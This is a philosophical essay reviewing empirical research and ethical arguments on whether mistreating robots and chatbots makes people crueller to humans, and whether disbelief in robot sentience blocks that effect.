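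Kant's theory does not easily explain the property offences. If tormenting dogs deadens a man's pity, that might explain why he beats his wife, but it hardly explains why he steals cars. A general disregard for other people and their rules would explain all three. Glenn Walters pooled the available studies in 2013 and found that animal cruelty was associated with non-violent offending about as strongly as with violent offending. In Massachusetts, animal abuse was also no more likely to come before a person's other offences than after them.

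Darling cites the overlap between animal abuse and child abuse, and Sweeney replies that the two may have a common cause. Punishing someone for hurting an animal might prevent him from later hurting a person, but Sweeney points out that punishing him for hurting a person might equally prevent him from hurting an animal. Flattery accepts that a trait such as lack of empathy could explain both kinds of abuse in some people, but thinks that in others cruelty to animals plausibly helped to cause the later violence. Flattery adds that even where such a trait exists, continued cruelty would probably strengthen it. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the criminal records fit them no better than they fit Sweeney's explanation.

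Slaughterhouse work is a better test of Kant's idea, because people usually take the job for the wages, not because they are cruel. Johnson and Verdicchio, in an argument that Danaher summarises on Philosophical Disquisitions, point out that many farmers and abattoir workers do violence of a sort to animals without becoming violent toward people. This is true, but the work could still make such violence more likely, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

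Amy Fitzgerald and colleagues (2009) looked for such an effect in arrest records from 581 American counties between 1994 and 2002. Arrests for violent crime, including rape, rose with the number of slaughterhouse jobs in a county, but not with the number of jobs in comparable industries. The records don't show whether the people arrested worked in slaughterhouses. Jessica Slade and Emma Alleyne later reviewed studies of slaughterhouse workers and found high rates of depression and anxiety, as well as attitudes that support violence. Killing animals may cause these problems, but so may the injuries, low pay and insecure employment common in the industry.

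An experiment can rule out some of these explanations. Andy Martens and colleagues (2007) asked students to drop live bugs into a machine that appeared to grind them up but left them unharmed. Among students who saw some similarity between themselves and bugs, those told to kill more in a practice round went on to kill more when they could choose their own pace. How people regard a victim may therefore affect whether harming it leads to further harm. But seeing a bug as similar to oneself isn't the same as believing it is sentient, and the experiment didn't test whether killing bugs leads people to harm other kinds of beings. The researchers also explained the effect differently from Kant. They suggested that people kill again partly to justify having killed before.

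None of this research compares people who believe that animals feel with people who don't. Nearly all dog owners and slaughterhouse workers know that animals can suffer, or at least have never seriously denied it. If cruelty to animals does harden them, the hardening may depend on their belief that the animals feel pain, or they may just get used to the noise the animals make.

### Video games and punching bags

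Players of violent video games know that the characters they shoot feel nothing. If the shooting still makes them more aggressive, then believing that a target feels nothing doesn't completely prevent carry-over.

In a 2020 resolution, the American Psychological Association affirmed a small, reliable link between violent games and aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing. It found too little evidence to connect the games with serious violence. Flattery quotes the resolution as also linking the games to less empathy and less helpful behaviour, and argues that a proven link to aggression makes a link to violence more likely.

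Critics think the association overstated even the milder effects. Christopher Ferguson and colleagues (2020) redid the statistical review behind its 2015 resolution and found negligible relationships between violent games and either aggressive or helpful behaviour. However, they found stronger relationships with desensitisation, which is closer to what worried Kant. They warned that weak research methods had probably inflated the effects.

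Studies that follow the same children over time are more informative, because researchers can allow for how aggressive each child was at the start. Anna Prescott and colleagues (2018) combined 24 such studies of over 17,000 participants. A child whose exposure to violent games was one standard deviation above average later scored about 0.11 standard deviations higher on physical aggression, or 0.08 after the researchers allowed for other differences between children. Aaron Drummond and colleagues (2020) combined 28 studies and found a correlation of 0.06, which would account for less than half a percent of the differences in aggression. The two teams disagree mainly about whether an effect this small is worrying.

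Randomised experiments can show more about causes. Simone Kühn and colleagues (2019) had some adults play the violent crime game *Grand Theft Auto V* daily for two months, while others played a life-simulation game or no game. The researchers found no significant increase in aggression and no loss of empathy. Lukas Lengersdorff and colleagues (2023) tested Kant's worry more directly. Young men with little experience of violent games played *Grand Theft Auto V* for seven hours over two weeks, each killing about 2,800 characters on average, while a second group played a version without violence. Brain scans and ratings before and afterwards showed no sign that the killing had reduced their empathy for another person in pain.

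These experiments make it unlikely that games harden players a lot in a short time, though seven hours is very little compared with how long many teenagers play. Sweeney goes further, claiming that there is more evidence that violent games help adolescents than that they harm them. She cites studies in which players had better mental health, closer families and a more positive view of school than non-players. But happy teenagers with supportive families may have more chances to play. Sweeney criticises the media for treating a correlation between games and shootings as a cause, but she comes close to doing the same with the benefits of games.

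Two explanations fit the weak effects of games. An objector can say that players know nobody is getting hurt, and Flattery can say that a figure on a screen isn't lifelike enough to arouse much pity.

Punching bags feel nothing and don't look as though they do. Brad Bushman (2002) had 600 students write an essay, then gave them insulting comments on it that supposedly came from another student. Some hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who insulted them, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and some sat quietly. All of them could then punish the other student with blasts of noise. Students who thought about their critic while punching were the angriest and gave the harshest blasts, while those who sat quietly gave the mildest.

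So people can hit an object that nobody believes is sentient and then treat a person worse. But the students already had a grudge against that person, and brooding on it may explain most of the effect. This also fits the principle that violence against an object carries over only if it represents violence against someone. The result is therefore a reason to worry about a man who hits his robot while thinking of his boss, but it is much less informative about someone who kicks a robot dog out of boredom.

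The experiment also counts against Sweeney's suggestion that damaging robots might be a safe way to let out aggression. Guingrich and Graziano (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* after reviewing other research on venting. They discuss a designer's proposal for robots that would respond as if in pain when people threw knives at them, supposedly giving more relief than a pillow. They find little if any evidence that mistreating such machines would make people kinder to one another, and some reason to expect it to make people more aggressive.

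### Is a robot more like a dog or a game character?

Flattery gives two reasons why the research on games isn't very reassuring. First, no ethics board would allow an experiment to test whether years of gaming make people assault strangers when they have the chance, so the lack of a proven link to violence isn't surprising. Second, a robot is a physical object in the room, like an animal, so its behaviour will probably seem more like a sentient being's than a game character's does. Flattery concludes that research on animal cruelty is more relevant to robots than research on games is.

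The first reason is fair, but it doesn't explain away the experiments on empathy, which measured a much milder outcome than assault. The second depends on the claim in dispute. A robot dog resembles a real dog because it is physically present, and a game character because its owner believes that it feels nothing. The real dog is the better guide if lifelike behaviour governs people's habits, and the game character is better if belief does. Flattery says that the comparison with animals holds "from the point of view assumed in this paper", so an objector who doesn't share that point of view has no reason to accept it.

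Sweeney's comparison with games has the same weakness. She emphasises that players explicitly believe the characters feel no pain, just as people explicitly believe robots feel none. But that similarity makes games the right comparison only if explicit belief is what matters.

### Children who give orders to machines

Research on voice assistants and other talking machines avoids this problem because it studies what people do after dealing with the machines themselves. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues (2021) taught 22 children, aged five to ten, to say a made-up word, "bungo", to speed up an animated character when it spoke too slowly. When a parent later spoke slowly, about two-thirds of the children tried the word on the parent, often as a shared joke. Only four used it when a researcher spoke slowly.

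Writers have cited this study for opposite conclusions. Sweeney takes it to suggest that what children practise with artificial agents doesn't appear to carry over into their conversations with people, while *AI and Consciousness* lists it among studies that have observed carry-over. Each conclusion fits part of the results, because the word did carry over from the machine to people, but most of the children judged whom they could use it with. "Bungo" only asked someone to speed up, and no child had to ignore anyone's distress to say it, so the study can't show whether ignoring distress would spread as easily.

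Guingrich and Graziano describe a longer study in which researchers followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. The researchers reported that the aggressive tone children used for loud commands often "unintentionally seeps" into their conversations with friends and family. One father said that if he didn't listen, his son would start shouting, because the boy thought his father would respond to shouting as Google did.

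Children shouted at their parents before voice assistants existed, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much the device contributed. The parent's explanation also differs from Kant's. The boy had apparently learned that shouting gets results, which he could learn from a device whether or not he thought it had feelings. The children aged five to seven in these families did believe that the device had feelings, thoughts and intentions. Even if the device did make them ruder, their case can't show whether disbelief would have prevented that.

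### Does carry-over depend on seeing a mind?

Guingrich and Graziano propose that it does. They think people rely on mental models, or schemas, to understand what they deal with. If someone sees a chatbot as conscious in the way a person is, talking to it activates much the same schema as talking to a person, so habits practised with one carry over to the other. If the chatbot seems more like a calculator, a different schema is active and the habits are less likely to carry over.

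On this theory, perceiving consciousness in a robot causes people's treatment of it to carry over to others. This is close to the belief objection's claim that beliefs about sentience govern habits. It would imply that people who see no mind in a robot can mistreat it without much risk to others. Guingrich and Graziano nevertheless reach a practical conclusion closer to Darling's. They think moral protection for AI is worth considering whether or not it is conscious, because so many people treat it as though it were.

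The theory supports the objection only in part, because the perception it refers to need not be an explicit belief. In one experiment, Jaime Banks gave 469 people stories about an agent called Ray, who was either a human or one of three machines. She asked them outright whether Ray had a mind, and also tested whether they explained Ray's behaviour in terms of thoughts and intentions. For the machines, people's answers to the direct question didn't match how they explained the behaviour. In another experiment, 134 people attributed more of a mind to a robot with a woman's face than to a text chatbot, whether the researchers described the program as simple or as capable of empathy.

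So a man might sincerely deny that his robot has a mind and still apply the schema he uses for people. If applying that schema is enough for carry-over, his denial won't prevent it, and the theory is closer to Flattery than to Sweeney. An objector would have to show that explicit disbelief stops the schema from activating, but both experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

Guingrich and Graziano's main evidence about conduct comes from an experiment by John Velez and colleagues, in which 184 people played a video game with a partner. Some believed the partner was a person, and others believed it was a computer. People who had a helpful partner and thought it was human were more generous to a stranger in a later exchange of money. Those who thought their helpful partner was a computer expected less in return from the stranger and gave less. So people's beliefs about their partner seem to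 have affected whether its kindness made them kinder. But they were responding to how the partner treated them, not to how they had treated it. Sentience also wasn't the only difference between the computer and a person. The computer had no choice about being kind, which may have left players with no urge to pass its kindness on.

### Experiments with chatbots

Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, ran two experiments that varied almost only what participants believed about their partner. Participants spent two and a half minutes working with the partner on a funny caption for a photograph. Some believed the partner was an AI, and others believed it was a person called Alex. It was always GPT-4, with slightly different instructions to make Alex sound human. Participants then rated a caption ("Im bearly full!") supposedly written by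 another participant, Taylor.

People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor a lower rating. The difference was between 0.21 and 0.24 standard deviations, so if researchers picked one person from each group at random, the one who had worked with "Alex" would give the higher rating about 56 or 57 times in 100. The gap remained when participants thought that Taylor would never see the rating. Other people found the two groups' captions equally funny, so participants hadn't simply got used to better jokes.

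During the conversations, people had been more demanding with the supposed AI and had shown it less warmth, although they were about as polite to it. Tey and colleagues think this demanding attitude carried over to Taylor. If so, believing that they were talking to a machine led people to behave more coldly, and the coldness spread. A defender of the belief objection would hope that this belief prevented such spread.

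Every participant had worked with a partner of one kind or the other, so a few pleasant minutes with "Alex" may have made some participants more generous without the AI making anyone harsher. The article also doesn't show that the most demanding participants were the harshest judges. Giving a weak pun a low mark is much milder than cruelty, and participants hadn't had to overcome any pity for the AI, because it had given them no reason to feel any.

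In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) instead controlled how people treated the machine. They recruited Americans with supervisory jobs, who worked with ChatGPT on a company's response to a dangerous toy. Depending on their group, participants had to praise ChatGPT's answers and encourage it to feel proud, blame it and say it should feel ashamed, express anger, or stay neutral. Afterwards, each wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had admitted forgetting an important product test. Two raters who didn't know which group each writer was in scored 151 emails from 1 to 5.

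| Average score of the emails | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

These differences are fairly large, and because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the instructions presumably caused them. But Bernays and colleagues report no significant difference between either group and the people who stayed neutral, so blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them kinder. Bernays and colleagues also report no such effect from expressing anger. If harshness in general carried over, angry participants should have been harsher to Jamie as well.

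The two tasks may also have been too similar. Participants had just spent several minutes telling ChatGPT that its work was shameful, so the same phrases would have come easily when they then had to write to someone else whose work had been poor. This effect could wear off within minutes. It also differs from the hardening that worried Kant. The participants didn't choose to scold ChatGPT, and the researchers report no measure of whether anyone felt bad about doing so or thought that it could feel ashamed.

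Tey and colleagues varied what people believed about their partner and let them treat it as they liked, while Bernays and colleagues told people how to treat a partner they all knew was a chatbot. A study that combined the two methods would test the belief objection directly. Half the participants would believe their partner was a person and half that it was an AI. Within each half, some would be told to blame the partner and others to stay neutral. If blaming the partner made people equally harsh to Jamie in both halves, believing the partner was a machine would not have protected Jamie. If only those who thought they had blamed a person became harsher, that would be good evidence for the objection, at least for effects that last a few minutes.

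Neither experiment had appeared when Flattery wrote that no known study showed a causal link between treating robots badly and treating humans badly. There is now some evidence that how people treat a chatbot affects how they treat a person immediately afterwards, though only in the tone of an email to an imaginary person. No experiment seems to have had people mistreat a lifelike robot and then measured how they treated other people, either immediately or over months.

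AI can also make people colder toward others when they haven't mistreated it. Longoni (2025), in *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes*, reports that people who feel an AI has treated them unfairly tend to be less helpful to other people afterwards. PsyPost's *Assimilation induced dehumanization* describes research linking the perception of a robot as socially and emotionally capable to greater support for harsh workplace practices, such as invasive tracking of employees. The proposed explanation is that seeing robots as more human leads people to see other humans as more machine-like. If that is right, believing that robots have feelings doesn't guarantee kindness to humans. But the people in these studies hadn't been cruel to anything, so their behaviour isn't evidence that cruelty to robots carries over to humans.

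### Habits that stay in one setting

Research on learning suggests how a person could lose a reaction in one setting and keep it elsewhere. A rat that has learned to fear a tone followed by electric shocks will gradually stop freezing if it hears the tone many times without a shock. But if this happens in a different box from the one where it got the shocks, its fear often returns when it goes back to the first box. Mark Bouton, a psychologist who has studied the effect for decades, concludes that the rat still remembers its fear and has also learned that the tone is harmless in the second box.

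A setting in this sense can be an internal state as well as a place. Bouton and his colleagues also found that rats which lost their fear while on a tranquilliser became afraid again without the drug. Perhaps a thought can also be a setting. Someone who kicks a robot dog while thinking "this is a machine" might learn that yelps don't matter when he is thinking that. When his daughter cries, he isn't thinking that, so his pity returns in full. This would explain how people could form the separate habits that the objection depends on.

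The order of learning also favours the objector. In these experiments, the first lesson usually spreads to new settings more easily than a later one that contradicts it. People learn to respond to crying in early childhood, from other people, and learn to ignore robots much later, if at all. We would therefore expect the later lesson to stay in the setting where they learned it. However, nobody knows whether pity follows the same rules as fear learned from electric shocks.

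Doctors are the most familiar human example. Surgeons have to stop flinching at incisions to do their job. Yawei Cheng and colleagues (2007) showed acupuncturists and other people images of needles going into hands, feet and faces. Brain regions involved in pain responded in the other people but not noticeably in the acupuncturists. This shows that experts can lose or control a reaction to something they see every day. It doesn't show whether acupuncturists care less when their own children get hurt. Melanie Neumann and colleagues (2011) reviewed 18 studies of medical training and concluded that students' and young doctors' empathy tends to decline. Most of those studies relied on doctors' reports about themselves, often about their attitude to patients, so a doctor could score lower without feeling less empathy for family.

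A surgeon believes that her patient can feel pain, while someone who kicks a robot doesn't believe that the robot can. If the surgeon's lack of reaction to cutting into people doesn't carry over outside the operating theatre, disbelief in their sentience can't be the reason. The reasons must be the gowns, the anaesthetic and her knowledge that she is helping. So even if research eventually shows that people who hit robots treat one another no worse, it won't follow that their beliefs about sentience are the reason.

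Sweeney's comparison with sport raises the same difficulty. She suggests that boxing and rugby let people practise aggression safely because they take place in a restricted context, with rules. But boxers know that their opponents feel the punches, so if they are gentle outside the ring, it is because of the rules and the restricted context. It also isn't clear that these always confine aggression to the sport. Inger Endresen and Dan Olweus (2005) followed Norwegian boys over two years and found that those who took up boxing, wrestling, weightlifting or martial arts became more antisocial outside sport, though the boys may have picked this up from other people at the gym.

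How well "this is a machine" works as a setting probably depends on how reliably it separates robots from people. It may work well for someone who has one robot dog and kicks it only in the garage, but it seems less likely to work for someone who spends all day in a chat window with both bots and people. Tey and colleagues mention customer service lines that pass people from one to the other. A customer who has been snapping at the bot may keep snapping for several messages before he notices that a person is now answering.

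Animals that lose a fear in several settings are more likely to remain unafraid in a new one, so therapists who treat phobias have patients practise in many places. By the same reasoning, a man who mistreats many kinds of robot, at home, at work and in the street, is more likely to carry the habit over to people than a man who mistreats only one kind, even if they are equally certain that robots feel nothing.

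## Which arguments from animals to robots does the objection weaken?

The Indirect Robots Argument is one of several arguments that rely on a likeness between robots and animals. Someone might instead argue that a robot that behaves like a dog deserves a dog's moral status, that tormenting it is vicious whatever happens afterwards, or that passers-by shouldn't have to watch it being tormented. None of these arguments depends on the prediction that a man who kicks his robot will treat people worse. Sweeney raised the belief objection against that prediction, so the objection may not weaken the other arguments.

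### If it behaves like a dog

Danaher's view that behaviour is the best evidence of another being's feelings is part of a rule about evidence that he calls *ethical behaviourism* on Philosophical Disquisitions. If sentience gives a being moral status, anyone who claims that a particular being has or lacks this status needs evidence that others can check, and Danaher thinks behaviour outweighs every other kind. So if a robot behaves like a sentient animal, and none of its other behaviour counts against this, people should treat it as having moral status.

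He doesn't claim that behaviour gives a being its moral status. A robot could pass his test and still feel nothing, but people would have no better grounds for saying that it feels nothing than for saying the same of a dog. He also doesn't claim that today's robots pass. If a robot dog yelps when someone kicks it but then trots back to the same person without limping or flinching, its later behaviour counts against taking the yelp as a sign of pain.

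The belief objection describes what people believe about robots, so it doesn't affect Danaher's argument about what they ought to believe. The Cartesians' certainty that dogs felt nothing didn't give anyone else a reason to agree. If anything, Danaher's rule threatens the objection. Once a robot met his standard, people who still denied that it felt anything would be misjudging the evidence, and those who changed their minds would lose whatever protection their disbelief had given them. Sweeney acknowledges in a note that beliefs about which systems feel pain "are themselves open to challenge", and gives Danaher's view as an example.

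The objection could be right about habits even if a robot deserves protection for its own sake. People who mistreat the robot might stay kind to one another because they wrongly think it is just a machine, but that would no longer be a reason to leave them free to hit it.

Danaher's rule is most doubtful where it lets behaviour outweigh everything else. Dogs have nervous systems much like ours, and we share an evolutionary history with them in which pain helped animals survive. A robot may yelp only because an engineer added the sound to please customers. Someone who knows this has a reason to discount the robot's yelp even if it sounds exactly like a dog's.

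The operations on newborn babies test Danaher's view, because doctors learned from stress hormones about distress that the babies' stillness had hidden. Danaher could reply that the hormones are evidence of distress only because they also rise in patients who cry out. This is a good reply, but he would still be accepting that facts about the inside of a body can correct what its behaviour suggests. An objector can then ask why facts about the inside of a robot shouldn't do the same.

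### Cruelty without a victim

In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow (2020) imagines a man who beats a robot dog that flinches, cowers and cries out, and who finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. The man bought the robot for this purpose. Sparrow also imagines a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black, who speaks politely to the white one but swears at the black one and beats it. Sparrow expects many people to condemn both men without first asking how they treat human beings.

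Sparrow wants to explain these judgments without claiming that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty elsewhere. He thinks opinion about whether fantasies shape behaviour is so divided that an argument relying on it persuades only people who already agree. He instead uses virtue ethics, a tradition that comes largely from Aristotle and focuses on character. On this view, virtues and vices consist partly of typical thoughts, emotions and fantasies. Sparrow argues that only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, so the pleasure itself is enough to make the act vicious.

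He recognises that cruelty to a robot can never hurt it, but thinks this makes little difference. A failed attempt at murder is nearly as bad as a successful one, he points out, because the motive is the same. The comparison fails because an attempt depends on what the person believes. A man who stabs a heap of pillows has attempted murder if he thinks his rival is asleep under the blanket, but not if he knows they are only pillows. Likewise, someone who kicks a robot dog and is sure it feels nothing isn't trying to cause pain.

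So belief affects whether the act is cruel, but doesn't settle it. A person can be cruel by wanting to cause pain, by not caring whether he causes it, or by enjoying the sight of it. A man who is certain that his robot feels nothing can't be trying to hurt it or be callous about its pain. But he can still enjoy the whimpering because it sounds like suffering, and might be disappointed if someone switched off the sound. That is reasonable evidence of a cruel streak. His enjoyment is weaker evidence if he just likes seeing things fall over. Sweeney mentions children who find it hilarious to fling the figure in a skateboarding game at a wall, which she attributes to a harmless love of slapstick.

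The case of the butlers doesn't depend on sentience. Their owner presumably has the same beliefs about whether each machine is sentient, so those beliefs can't explain why he beats only the black one. The obvious explanation is contempt for black people, which the objection doesn't excuse.

Kicking a robot often reveals very little by itself about a person's character. In Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023), Sparrow describes a young woman who kicked a four-legged robot in the head, and calls her impulse "quintessentially human". Since governments increasingly use robots to watch and police people, he thinks some hostility towards them in public places may be a healthy sign in a democracy. Sparrow suggests that asking what sort of person would kick a robot might give us a reason to control our tempers with machines or a reason to give police robots "the boot".

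It is also unclear how much an argument from character can justify. If beating a robot only reveals cruelty, a man who only daydreams about beating his robot is no better than one who does it. Sparrow answers that beating a robot expresses attitudes that are wrong in themselves. Someone who shouts racist abuse in an empty house arguably does wrong in this way, though few people would want a law against it. *Sympathy for Dolores* (Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald, 2020) accepts a similar limit, arguing from virtue that people owe robots some moral consideration but denying that robots have rights.

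### Can anyone be kind to a robot?

Sparrow doesn't think people can show virtue by treating robots well. He imagines someone who pats a robot dog every day, cuddles it, takes it for "walks" and gives it "treats", and he finds nothing to admire. First, he argues that people should be more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice, because there are more ways to be vicious than virtuous and a community suffers more from overlooking a vice than a virtue. Second, he argues that virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works. A person who directs kindness at something that can't benefit from it lacks this understanding. Sparrow makes an exception for someone who understandably mistakes the robot for a real animal.

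He says that audiences at his talks seemed to share these intuitions, but he hadn't tested them in an experiment. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, answers that even if most people condemn vice more readily than they praise virtue, perhaps they ought to praise virtue more.

Coeckelbergh's main reply to Sparrow is that vice requires knowledge too. A vicious person has to know how to do wrong and that it is wrong, and someone who does harm without realising it isn't vicious. If false beliefs about the world prevent virtue, they should also prevent vice. Coeckelbergh wants to treat the two alike so that kindness to robots can count, but treating them alike is also consistent with counting neither kindness nor cruelty to robots. If cruelty has to be intentional, someone who is sure that a robot can't be hurt seems to lack the intention. The reply therefore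 supports the objection at least as much as it supports praising kindness to robots.

Coeckelbergh also asks how many false beliefs it takes to spoil an act of kindness. A woman might know that a robot is a machine but think it is intelligent, when someone is controlling it remotely. It would be harsh to say this one mistake makes it impossible for her to act virtuously. Sparrow would have to specify which mistakes matter, the most obvious candidate being a mistake about whether the robot can feel.

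In another reply, Coeckelbergh suggests that people could practise kindness on robots in order to be kind to humans later, as pilots practise in simulators. Pilots in simulators and people treated for fear of heights in virtual reality know the setting is unreal, but what they learn there still works outside it. However, pity may not carry over in the way that a skill like landing a plane does. The reply also relies on the causal claim that Sparrow was trying to avoid, so the belief objection applies again.

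Sparrow himself warns robotics researchers against dismissing that claim altogether, because they rely on something like it when they promote robots for education. A company that tells parents its robot teaches children to share can't easily tell legislators that what children do to the robot has no effect on their behavior.

Elsewhere Coeckelbergh makes a broader comparison with what he calls "the Kantian dog". He sets aside whether robots can feel and looks to how people relate to them for reasons to treat them well. He proposes four conditions and thinks any one of them is enough to give a robot some indirect moral standing. Being certain that the robot feels nothing does not affect all four conditions in the same way.

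| Condition | Does certainty that the robot feels nothing defeat it? |
|---|---|
| Other people would think badly of someone who mistreated the robot, or fear that he would mistreat humans | Partly, because they may judge him less harshly |
| Someone is attached to the robot | No, because mistreating it would still upset that person |
| People play or work with the robot and benefit from doing so | No, because they would still lose a partner |
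| People seriously doubt whether the robot matters morally | Yes, for anyone who has no doubt |

The objection does least to weaken arguments based on attachment and shared activity. If a robot comforts a patient, a visitor has a good reason not to hit it, whatever either of them believes about its feelings. But the visitor has the same kind of reason not to tear up the patient's photographs. These conditions protect robots as things people value, and the comparison with dogs adds little. Coeckelbergh accepts that such arguments can cover teddy bears too, though he expects lifelike robots to meet the conditions more fully.

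### What passers-by see

In *Should violence against robots be banned?*, Mamak (2022) defends a ban that doesn't require any view about what robots feel or how hitting them affects the people who do it. It would apply only to violence in public, and its purpose would be to protect public morality. In a later book chapter, Mamak argues that witnesses find such violence unpleasant and immoral, and compares the ban to laws against drinking alcohol or being naked in public. Neither act is bad in itself, but both are unwelcome in some places. He thinks legislators could act in the short term because they wouldn't have to wait for agreement about robots' moral status.

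Flattery notes that Mamak would leave private violence against robots legal. A French law of 1850 set a precedent by punishing people for mistreating domestic animals only if they did so in public. The Indirect Robots Argument has the opposite emphasis, because a man who beats his robot in private every night may become callous without upsetting anyone.

Property law already forbids smashing someone else's robot. Mamak's ban would also cover an owner who beats his own robot in the town square, or a stranger who kicks one without damaging it.

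The belief objection has little force against this proposal. The attacker's beliefs don't matter, and the reaction to the video of Spot suggests that people watching an attack can be upset even when they know the victim is a robot. From across the street, they may not even know it's a robot. But belief could affect how upset they are. Sweeney compares seeing a robot attacked with watching a staged fight in a film, which disturbs people much less than a real fight in a public place.

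Sweeney's stronger argument is that distress alone can't justify a ban. Many people find visible tattoos and unusual piercings distasteful, but a liberal society doesn't ban them. Millions of people, including children, watch boxers injure each other on television, and she argues that violent sports would also have to be banned if an upsetting sight were reason enough. Mamak could answer that boxing fans choose to watch, whereas a woman walking her son to school doesn't choose to see a man hit a robot with a bat. Tattoos are harder for him to answer, since nobody chooses which strangers to pass in the street. He needs to explain why hitting a robot is more like public nudity than like having a facial tattoo.

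Existing law might already cover the worst cases. Sweeney says someone who swears loudly and repeatedly near children could face a charge of disturbing the peace. A man who screams at a robot while beating it outside a school could presumably face the same charge.

A special ban could also catch people with serious reasons for attacking a robot. According to *Robot vandalism* (2026), some of the destruction is ideological or political rather than malicious, and belongs to wider struggles over public space and power. A protester who kicks a police robot may upset onlookers as much as a bored teenager does, but a law against the protester's kick restricts political expression as well as violence. (If the protester wrecks the robot, property law applies to both of them.)

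### Reminding people or redesigning robots

If cruelty to robots does make people crueller, the best way to prevent this effect depends on how much people's beliefs about robot sentience matter. The easiest remedy would be to have robots occasionally remind people that they feel nothing. Danaher, on Philosophical Disquisitions, associates this suggestion with people who share Johnson and Verdicchio's outlook, and says it needs careful testing.

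Reminders might not help much, because people already convinced that robots aren't sentient would learn nothing new from them. They could help only people who are unsure or mistaken. If people harden by overriding their pity, reminders could even do harm by giving them an excuse to override it each time the robot whimpered.

Margaret Boden and colleagues proposed in 2017 that designers shouldn't use illusions of emotion to exploit vulnerable users, and that robots' "machine nature should be transparent". Flattery, who quotes the principle, observes that a see-through panel over the robot's circuits, or instructions for finding one, would satisfy it. The principle is meant to stop companies from taking advantage of people who think a robot loves them, and for that purpose users only need to be able to find out the truth.

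Flattery's own principle is to "Minimize Sentient Appearance", which means making robots seem as little like sentient beings as possible, other things being equal. A robot dog with visible circuits would satisfy Boden and colleagues' principle but violate Flattery's if it still yelped and cowered. Visible circuits can correct a false belief, but Flattery thinks that dealing with a lifelike robot may affect people's habits even when their beliefs about it are true.

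Flattery reaches this principle by arguing that if lifelike robots endanger people's character, a law protecting them would protect the source of the danger. Unlike the dogs in Kant's argument, robots that whimper exist only if people choose to build them. Johnson and Verdicchio offered redesign as one possible remedy, but Flattery says that anyone who accepts the Indirect Robots Argument should normally prefer redesign to legal protection, because it would reduce the danger more effectively and avoid a divisive change in the law.

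The invented formula for carry-over shows when a reminder would work better and when a redesign would. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 30% chance that his robot dog can feel, and its likeness in behaviour is 0.5. A reminder might convince him that it feels nothing, while a redesign might lower the likeness from 0.5 to 0.1.

| | Weight of belief 0.8 | Weight of belief 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
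| Reminder that convinces him | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Redesign | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The reminder works better than the redesign if belief matters most, but worse if behaviour does. For an owner who was already certain, the reminder would not reduce the carry-over in either column, while the redesign would cut it by four-fifths in both, although at a weight of 0.8 the carry-over was only 0.10 to begin with. A quieter robot would probably also give an unsure owner less reason to suspect that it suffers, so the table may understate the benefit of redesign.

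Redesign also has problems. Danaher thinks people tend to humanise anything that seems to act for itself, which is close to what makes something a robot. Removing every feature that encourages this might mean not building robots at all. Flattery's principle is less demanding. It concerns features that trigger involuntary reactions and doesn't forbid everything people might choose to treat as a companion, which could include even the rocks that people kept as pets in the 1970s. But designers may find it difficult to predict what will trigger a reaction. For example, the landmine robot upset a colonel just by continuing to crawl after it lost its legs.

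Danaher also doubts that redesign separates robots from animals as sharply as Johnson and Verdicchio suppose. He mentions Douglas Adams's fictional cow that wants to be eaten, and suggests that genetic engineers might one day produce an animal that shows no outward sign of suffering. Most people would want to know whether such an animal still suffered before they agreed to treat it as they liked. The same question would arise about a robot that could feel, because a designer could remove its whimper without relieving its pain. Flattery rules out this danger by assuming that robots can't feel, but anyone less certain has reason to be cautious about removing their signs of distress.

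### The cost in care homes

Paro was designed to do what Flattery's principle discourages. Sweeney reports that Paro benefits dementia patients and their caregivers, and that social robots can replace pets where a living animal would pose an ethical risk. She fears that robot rights would be an unwelcome regulatory hurdle in a field that needs innovation. The size of that hurdle would depend on which rights robots had. People could still stroke Paro if beating it were banned, but a ban on switching it off or reprogramming it could make it useless to a care home.

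Flattery's principle could do more harm than a rule against beating, because a Paro that didn't respond like an animal would be little more than a cushion. But Flattery accepts that other moral reasons can outweigh the principle. For example, a robot may need lifelike features to provide important healthcare, and some robots might help people improve their character where other methods wouldn't work. Flattery therefore recommends judging each use separately.

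Transparency also has drawbacks here. Someone with dementia who finds Paro comforting might be distressed to see its circuits, or might forget them within minutes. Boden and colleagues object to illusions that exploit vulnerable people, and a care home that uses Paro to calm a frightened patient isn't obviously exploiting her. The manufacturer clearly would be exploiting her if it made Paro whimper until her family paid for an upgrade.

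Designers might keep most of the benefit by removing only the signs of pain. Paro could nuzzle a patient who stroked it and go still if she hit it, so she wouldn't get used to hearing it cry. But a cry can also make someone stop, so designers would first need to find out whether patients hit a silent robot more often, and whether they then became rougher with the staff.
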